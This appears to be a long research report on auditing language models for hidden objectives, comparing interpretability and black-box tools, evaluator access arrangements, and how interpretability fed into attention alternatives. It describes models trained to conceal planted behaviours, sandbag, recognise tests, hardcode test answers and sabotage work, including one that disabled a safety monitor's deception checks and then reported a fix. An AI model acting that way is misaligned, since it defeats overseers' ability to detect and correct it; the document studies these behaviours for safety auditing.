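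The verbalizer may also have partly recalled the invented paper instead of reading it from an activation, because it started as a copy of the model organism and its own weights held knowledge of the paper. This matters less for an audit than for a scientific claim about activations, since the knowledge came from the target model either way. But it means that retraining a copy in some simpler way might also make it reveal the aim.

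### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A result from one model organism may depend on that model's quirks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, built from 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, one secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them to hide the behaviour, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model on replies that revealed nothing. KTO, a stronger method, also used the model's earlier confessions as examples to avoid. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment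 training make 56 models. After KTO, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 2% of test prompts, down from about 51%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each configuration, for 896 runs per configuration. At the end of a run it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

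The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, according to the paper, or about 37% according to Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier blog post. The three best tools were all black-box.

- Text completion sends the model raw text with no chat formatting and lets it continue. It reached 58.0%.
- User sampling has the model write the user's message, as in the earlier game. It reached 53.2%.
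- Prefilling writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets it finish. It reached 51.6%.

These figures are for "scaffolded" versions, in which another language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the three techniques did no better than conversation. The tools count as black-box because they don't use activations, but they require more than a chat window because the auditor has to control how the text reaches the model. A company's public product may not allow that.

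### Where white-box tools helped

The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering vector, and the logit lens, which converts middle-layer activations into predicted words. They did best on models that had learned from documents and then had the weaker concealment training. On those models, average success was 46.9% with the tools, compared with 40.2% with conversation alone and 86.6% with scaffolded text completion.

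White-box tools made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and had the weaker concealment training. They lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles and steering vectors derived from prompts that made models confess. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

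The best case for SAEs involved a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The blog post is inconsistent about which model this was, but the paper identifies it as one trained on documents and then given the weaker concealment training. The agent exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with an SAE, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy.

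That is a large difference for a single model, but the researchers picked it as an illustration from hundreds of combinations of tool and model. The SAE was not the best option even on this model, since activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic staff. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. When asked to write user messages, the model wrote some from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried the same request with users from different companies and saw that the responses differed. Ordinary prompts don't contain this trigger, so a probe or SAE run on them may find nothing.

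### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the model begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helped so much because it produced varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

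Noisy tools also distracted agents from better strategies. One kind of steering vector, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. Some agents received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through many invented scenarios. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and did slightly worse overall.

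Finally, an agent could have the right evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. An SAE found a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the feature's label identified only the topic and not what the model did wrong. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hardcoding.

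These failures are partly due to the agent, Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might ask better questions, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The benchmark therefore measures what tools add to a fairly weak auditor. A stronger auditor could get more out of an SAE, but also out of plain conversation, so its need for the SAE might not grow.

### Making a model less suspicious of a test

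Auditing games mostly leave out models that suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed this by using steering vectors to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on recognising the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic made such vectors for its later audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and a matching prompt without that statement. They ran the model on both and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

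They then subtracted the resulting vector, at several strengths, while the model took nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no sign of suspicion even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the suspicion the model voiced and the suspicion an NLA measured.

Steering to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested is perhaps the clearest case in which an audit gains something from internals that conversation can't easily provide. Auditors can also make the test more realistic, but they can't be sure the model finds it convincing. A steering vector, however, may change more than suspicion. If it also weakened the model's caution, the model would misbehave more for reasons unrelated to the test. The vectors were weak enough that the model generally remained coherent, but this doesn't rule out subtler side effects.

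The technique requires white-box access, matched prompts and the ability to change activations while the model runs, but no SAE, attribution graph or NLA.

### Catching saboteurs from their transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work. For training examples, they instructed a model to commit sabotage while doing real tasks, then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the record. Two models not trained to sabotage served as controls.

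For each audit, Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting scenarios. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. The auditor was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each control. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

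Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. A human auditor was needed to find the evidence against the other two, and did so by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Petri had correctly flagged individual transcripts from both models, but that evidence was lost in the overall results. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for sabotage instead of 3, the average rises by less than 0.06, which is easy to miss when the control models also misbehave sometimes.

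The audit did not need an SAE or NLA, but the sabotaging models had not learned to hide. One wrote in its visible reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The result shows that behavioural audits can catch a model that sabotages rarely but openly. It provides little evidence about whether they can catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The auditors did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers later applied SAEs to two of the models, they found active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But one feature that might have looked incriminating correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging,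 and the researchers could not agree on whether SAEs would have helped.

### Whether planted flaws make audits too easy

Nearly all these results come from flaws that researchers planted, usually through brief extra training on one subject. A real hidden objective might develop gradually over long and varied training. The results could overstate the power of white-box tools if planted flaws leave unusually clear traces in activations. They could also understate the need for such tools if planted flaws are easier to expose through conversation than real hidden objectives.

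There is good evidence that audits of models with planted behaviors make the tools look better than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Any difference in how easily tools found a quirk would then be due mainly to the training method.

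*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all gave very different results for different versions of the same quirk. The most realistic training method, which mixed examples of the quirk into a model's original training, often produced models that were harder to interpret. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's replies. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. Measures of a model organism's realism also correlated with how well audits of it worked, though the paper did not show that realism caused the difference.

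*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary models rather than planted flaws. An agent looked for the behaviour, then changed one detail of the prompt at a time to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function used the names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

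The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether specific changes of this kind would affect a model's behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across settings, and none was distinguishable from zero.

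Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games. A planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary behaviour, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt. The tools tended to pick up both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA descriptions explicitly included that connection for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

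The same study questions how much NLAs help auditors come up with explanations. The researchers described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an NLA, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if a language model can suggest the cause, an auditor mainly needs a way to test it.

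The tools might still find a hidden objective. A concealed goal may be more like a planted secret than a coding mistake, because the model carries it into conversations where it isn't obviously relevant. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues also say that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. They still regard the output of activation-reading tools as only suggestive evidence of what caused a behaviour, and recommend confirming the cause by experiment where possible.

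Planted flaws also help black-box methods. Models that learned a behaviour from documents readily reveal it when they continue raw text, which resembles their training format. The overt saboteurs left evidence in plain view. The agents in these games also know there is something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model may find nothing and have to decide when to stop. A model that concealed its aim well would remove many of these advantages, so the games probably understate how much auditors need some view of a model's internals.

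Results on the hardest AuditBench models suggest that today's tools don't meet this need. These models learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Average success was 22.2%, and no tool, white-box or black-box, beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Deception researchers therefore depend less on current interpretability tools than is assumed in the objection from shared tools. But they have a strong reason to develop better ones, and that kind of work is the most likely to produce methods others can use.

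The table compares the measured gains with the best alternative available in each case.

| Tool | Audit | Measured gain | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained with the planted documents | Reward-model organism, 2025 agents | Agents could succeed; they failed with an SAE trained without the documents | Semantic search of the training data |
| SAE trained on general text | Reward-model organism, 2026 agents | No reliable gain | Search of the pretraining text, or an NLA |
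| NLA | Reward-model organism, 2026 agents | Success without training data; a higher success rate with all the data; no gain with pretraining text only | Search of the pretraining text, if available |
| Five white-box tools, on average | AuditBench, document-trained models with weaker concealment | 40.2% to 46.9% | Scaffolded text completion, 86.6% |
| Five white-box tools, on average | AuditBench, models with stronger concealment | Loss of 3.5 to 3.8 points | Scaffolded text completion for document-trained models (82.6%); little for the others |
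| SAE | AuditBench, one model opposed to AI regulation | 1 to 8 of 16 runs | Scaffolded prefilling or text completion, 15 of 16 |
| Steering against test awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | More misbehaviour in some Sonnet 4.5 scenarios; less suspicion in Opus 4.6 | More realistic tests, a partial substitute |
| Petri transcripts and a human reviewer | Three overt saboteurs and two controls | All five classified correctly | Petri's overall results alone, one saboteur of three |
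| Activation oracle, NLA or SAE | Ordinary behaviour in unmodified models | None | Changing the prompt and running the model again |

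## Access, computing and trained people

The most successful techniques in the auditing games included text completion and searches of the training data. Outside auditors can't use either on a frontier model without the developer's permission, so their choice of tools depends on the access the developer grants. That access can also reveal information that would help a rival build models.

### What each level of access permits

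*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access to models. Most audits at the time consisted of questioning the model and reading its answers, which shows an auditor only how it responds to the prompts they tried. With white-box access, an auditor can also use gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the network would change the output. Gradients show which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, so the auditor doesn't have to find them by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which may bring out abilities that safety training only suppressed.

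Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows how a developer built a model can choose better tests.

Some models can now tell when they are being tested, which has strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research cites such models in arguing that this access should include white-box access.

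| Access | Deception tools it permits | What it could teach a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Conversation and automated tests such as Petri | Little that a customer couldn't learn |
| Control of the prompt format | Prefilling, text completion and user sampling | Little more |
| Raw written reasoning | Monitors that read the reasoning | Worked solutions for training a cheaper model |
| Token probabilities | Comparing how likely the model is to admit or deny a lie | More detailed examples for training an imitation |
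| Activations | Linear probes and SAEs, and steering if the auditor can also change activations | The network's width and depth, and how it represents concepts |
| Weights | Attribution graphs, activation oracles, NLAs and further training | The whole model |
| Training data | Searching for text that taught a behaviour | What the developer trains on, and in what proportions |
| Staff and internal records | Tracing a fault to a stage of training, and checking what the monitors cover | Which methods worked, which failed and why |

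A developer can permit the tools in that row without handing over the weights, by running the auditor's code on its own machines and returning only the results. It can also grant one kind of access without the others, so an auditor might read the training data but not the activations.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received different kinds of access for two evaluations. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used an online connection to access the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also received unpublished information about how developers used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving.

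Auditors can do a lot with outputs alone. Anthropic released Petri as an open-source toolbox in October 2025, and it works on any language model. The company has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor works inside a developer's offices and systems instead of testing a model from outside. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer's staff might have been using the model for months, and a misaligned model could already have tried to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught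 it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

After that attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026 the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the assignments.

Apollo Research has the broadest of these access arrangements. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI has offered selected unreleased models, checkpoints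 (versions saved during training), relevant training data, records of changes to training, and the behaviours its monitors have flagged.

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the company's monitors.

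According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce has the narrower task of judging how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking over six weeks. Its staff have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw reasoning, selected evaluations, old transcripts and the company's written safety arguments.

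Only Goodfire's assignment centres on interpretability. Its researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor, debug and align training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

As described, the other three assignments rely mostly on transcripts, training records and behavioural tests. Their assessors need OpenAI's cooperation far more than they need SAEs or attribution graphs.

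The terms limit what assessors can see and say. Transluce's staff must work on site, with equipment that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce plans to publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

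Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

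Several safety researchers consider these terms too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must notify OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

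By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly about its own pilot. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers thought this narrow scope might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

### What an assessor could take to a rival

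Details of how a model was trained would probably be more valuable to a competitor than findings about deception. METR's staff will read transcripts from a frontier reinforcement learning run, which could reveal the kinds of task OpenAI trains its models on. Apollo's staff will see records of changes to training, which could reveal what OpenAI tried and whether it worked. Learning that a compute-intensive method had failed could save a rival a lot of computing. Knowing that a model lied in a certain test would mainly help a rival improve its own safety testing.

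AI companies worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). The parties have discussed having the developer's employees watch assessors at work and barring assessors from being embedded at two companies at once. One of Reuters' sources said that the information a developer most wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk. For example, a detailed account of why training rewarded deception may also reveal how the training worked.

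On-site equipment makes it harder to copy files, and redaction keeps secrets out of reports, but assessors can still remember what they learn. A lesson such as "this kind of reward led to cheating, and that change fixed it" fits in one sentence. A ban on working for two companies at once wouldn't stop an assessor from joining the second a month after leaving the first.

OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before taking certain kinds of work. Secrets about a training run lose value as newer models replace the old one, so even a wait of several months could reduce the harm from leaks. But the wait protects trade secrets only if it covers work for competitors, not just jobs at the company under assessment.

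Rules on conflicts of interest often have a different purpose, which is to keep findings honest. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum wants assessors to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's more detailed standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who goes easy on a company because it has offered him a job at four times his salary. Closing these gaps would make the evaluator's report more trustworthy, but it would not stop an honest evaluator from taking useful knowledge to another developer.

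None of these measures limit what OpenAI itself learns from the assessors, either. If METR finds that models are cheating on certain training tasks, OpenAI can repair the tasks and may get a more capable model as well as a more honest one. Goodfire's assignment is supposed to produce findings that OpenAI's researchers use. This is a more direct route to capability spillover than a leak to a rival, and it doesn't require anyone to break a rule.

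### Open models and released tools

Researchers can avoid these negotiations by studying models with published weights, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they trained deception probes on Kimi K3. Several organisations have released tools for these models.

Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, according to its December 2025 announcement. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much data would cost about $2.2 million a month. Few academic groups could afford to make such a collection, but any of them can download Gemma Scope 2.

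Anthropic's NLAs are much cheaper to make. At $3 per chip-hour, the main training stage for the Gemma 3 27B NLA would cost about $1,700, not counting the warm start. Researchers who don't want to run anything themselves can use Neuronpedia, a website for browsing labelled features, trying steering and generating attribution graphs for open models.

These releases are also useful to people with no interest in deception. A student can use Neuronpedia to see how a model adds numbers, and a company that builds a product on Gemma can use Gemma Scope 2 to find out why the product fails. A frontier developer would gain less from the dictionaries, which don't carry over to its own model, but it could reuse the training code and the lessons about which designs work. Releasing a method therefore probably carries more risk of spillover than releasing a dictionary.

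Model organisms are useful to a narrower group. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that exploits biases in reward models, because Anthropic had kept the original private. They built the new version from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages and released it with its training data.

1. They trained Llama on the original synthetic documents describing the 52 biases.
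2. They had it write several replies to each prompt, scored the replies by how many relevant biases they exploited, and paired the two best with the two worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the high-scoring replies more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
3. They used an automated interrogator to get confessions, paired these with replies that concealed the goal, and applied DPO again.

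The researchers used DPO instead of the original's reinforcement learning, which needs more complicated software. They also reduced the computing needed by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Llama 3.3 70B contains tables of 67 million numbers each (8,192 by 8,192). At the team's setting, LoRA represents the change to such a table as the product of two smaller tables, which together have 4.2 million numbers (8,192 by 256 and 256 by 8,192), one-sixteenth as many.

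The replicated model was harder to audit than the original in one respect. Marks and colleagues found that the original mentioned reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. After concealment training, the replicated model revealed almost nothing under either method.

An SAE was more promising. Goodfire had already released one for the ordinary version of Llama, so Sheshadri and colleagues didn't have to train their own. They found a feature that was active both when the model exploited several biases and when it read the synthetic documents. But in the ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers didn't run an auditing game and weren't sure that the feature would have helped anyone who didn't already know the answer.

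The auditing-agents account on Hugging Face hosts 154 such models, including versions of Qwen whose names refer to hardcoding test cases and sandbagging on research. Their flaws have little commercial use, but the training methods are common, and a developer could also apply them to a product.

### Skills and the people who have them

Some skills learned in deception research are also useful for building models. Making a model organism involves writing training data, scoring replies and fine-tuning a large model, and developers do the same work to make a chatbot more helpful. Recording activations from a model that runs on many chips teaches an engineer to operate large systems. Reading thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating is good preparation for designing training tasks that are harder to cheat on. Other skills transfer less easily. For example, the ability to judge whether a model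 is lying or playing a role is of little use for improving its mathematics.

The same organisation, and sometimes the same person, may work on both deception detection and general-purpose interpretability. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported tests for the precursors of deception and an improved method for training sparse dictionaries. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, lead author on the 2025 paper about deception probes, also co-wrote the paper about the dictionary-training method.

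In at least one documented case, researchers moved from a deception-focused organisation to a company that works with model developers. In January 2025, Apollo Research published *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others, which describes a way to split a network's weights into simpler parts. By June, the three had published a successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, at Goodfire, whose customers include companies that want to improve their models. They had worked on general interpretability at Apollo, so their move is better evidence about the market for interpretability skills than about what deception research taught them.

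Other researchers have taken interpretability skills into safety work at large developers. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the 2025 study that compared SAE probes with ordinary ones. Kantamneni then co-wrote Anthropic's NLA paper, and Engels co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper on misuse probes. Both later projects had safety purposes, although the tools have other uses.

Bak-Coleman alleges that a "revolving door of personnel" connects members of the AI Evaluator Forum with the AI industry. That could affect an evaluator's independence, but it doesn't establish spillover, because people who move to an AI company may continue to work on safety. Measuring spillover through staff would require records of what people worked on before and after they moved, as well as their employers.

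## What the study of model internals has contributed to architecture and efficiency

The objection from shared tools depends on the assumption that understanding how a model works helps people improve it. A few published designs provide a test of this, because their creators linked each design to something researchers had observed inside a model and measured how much faster or better the design was.

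The best-documented cases all involve attention. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each new token, a head scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Because a head compares each token with all the earlier ones, a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons, which makes attention an obvious place to look for ways to reduce computation. Attention is also one of the easiest parts of a model to inspect, since the weights indicate which tokens a head drew on.

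### Induction heads and the recall test

Models predict a text better as they process more of it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of this improvement to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a story mentions "Inspector Quill" and later reaches the word "Inspector" again, two heads in different layers work together to make "Quill" the likely next word.

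1. The first head copies information about each token into the activation of the token after it. The activation for "Quill" now records that "Inspector" came before it.
2. At the second "Inspector", the induction head gives a high weight to the token whose record matches, which is "Quill", and raises its probability.

In earlier work on models with one or two layers, the team had found this mechanism by analysing the weights mathematically. Larger models were too complicated for that, so Olsson and colleagues gave them repeated random sequences, checked which heads behaved like induction heads, and switched off heads one at a time to measure the effect (ablation). They studied 34 models and performed more than 50,000 ablations.

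"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied how language models use earlier text to improve their predictions of later text, which is called in-context learning. It presented strong causal evidence that induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns seen earlier in the text, produce most of this improvement in small models without MLP layers. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, such as the finding that induction heads and the improvement appeared at the same early stage of training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers worked at Anthropic and hoped to make models safer, but they were not studying deception.

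Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to design a rival to attention. They were working on state space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. At each token, the model combines the previous summary *x*ᵢ₋₁ with the current input *u*ᵢ and produces an output *y*ᵢ:

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

The model learns the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* in training. The summary stays the same size however long the text gets, so the computation needed to generate each new token doesn't grow. But these models were worse than transformers at predicting language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

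They gave small versions two tests based on the work on induction heads. One of these, associative recall, uses sequences such as:

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

In one test, a model reads a sequence of letters and numbers in which each letter is a key and the number after it is its value. The sequence ends with a key that has appeared before, and the model has to supply its value. For example, the answer to "a 2 c 4 a" is 2. A two-layer attention model answered every test sequence correctly, while two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%. The state space models did much worse on a second test, which asks for the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens in different places.

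### A layer designed to pass the test

The new layer, H3, provides both abilities by combining two state space models with multiplication. In the example, it can recall the 2.

1. The first state space model delays its input by one step, so information about "a" is still available when the layer reaches "2".
2. The layer multiplies the delayed information by information about the current token. In the part of the layer that handles the key "a", the result is zero unless the previous token was "a", so only "2" gets through.
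3. The second state space model stores "2" in its summary.
4. The layer multiplies the stored value by information about the current token. This releases the "2" when "a" appears again.

H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall and 100% on the other test. It also did better than the older state space models on ordinary web text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second after a long prompt, compared with 520 for a transformer.

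Fu and colleagues credit research on induction heads for their tests and say the layer itself was loosely inspired by linear attention, an older attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. But their results suggest that interpretability deserves less credit for the hybrid than readers might infer from the headline figures. When they added two attention layers to one of the older state space models, its perplexity fell to 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6. The speed came from replacing most of the attention layers with running summaries, an idea that predates the tests. The study of induction heads contributed a way to make a fast kind of model better at language.

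Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, went further by removing attention. Hyena generalises H3, using more rounds of multiplication, and filters that can reach back over the whole text. The researchers chose its design using recall and pattern tests that they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the tests harder by enlarging the vocabulary. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. Its replacement for attention ran twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

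### What the recall test missed

A good score on a small test did not reliably predict recall in real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention by up to 2.1 perplexity points. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that repeated an uncommon pair of words from earlier in the text, which made up only 6.4% of all tokens. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

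The original tests required only one recall per sequence, always at the end, from a vocabulary of fewer than about 50 tokens. Real text can require many recalls, at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test with several queries per sequence. It helped them see that a layer needs to combine tokens differently depending on the text, as attention does. Hybrids with a small amount of selective attention closed 97.4% of the gap with attention.

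The problem was located without looking inside the models. Sorting tokens by whether they repeat an earlier pair requires only the text, and measuring a model's errors on them requires only its output probabilities. These black-box measurements provided the evidence that the original test, which came partly from interpretability, was too easy.

Designers could also have used a recall test without knowing about induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to research on memory from 1969 and 1982, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper on neural networks. But Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to think recall was important for language models in particular. This probably made the test more influential, but it is hard to say by how much.

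### Attention sinks and very long conversations

When a transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in each attention layer. This key-value cache saves the model from recomputing them, but it grows with every token. A simple way to limit its size is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this fails abruptly. With a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on a long book was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead reduced it to 5.40.

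To find out why the first four tokens mattered so much, the researchers plotted the attention weights of a smaller Llama 2 model. Above the bottom two layers, its heads consistently gave a large weight to the first token, whatever it was. When the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the position of these tokens evidently mattered more than their meaning.

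Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks and attribute them to the formula that turns scores into weights. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its weight is *e*^*s*ᵢ divided by the sum of *e*^*s*ⱼ over all tokens. The weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, so the model learns to put the surplus on a token that is always available.

Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and four others have scores of 0. The first receives about 97% of the weight and the others about 0.7% each. If an engineer deletes the first token from the cache, the other four receive 25% each, nearly 40 times as much as before. The head then passes on a large amount of information from tokens that would normally contribute almost nothing.

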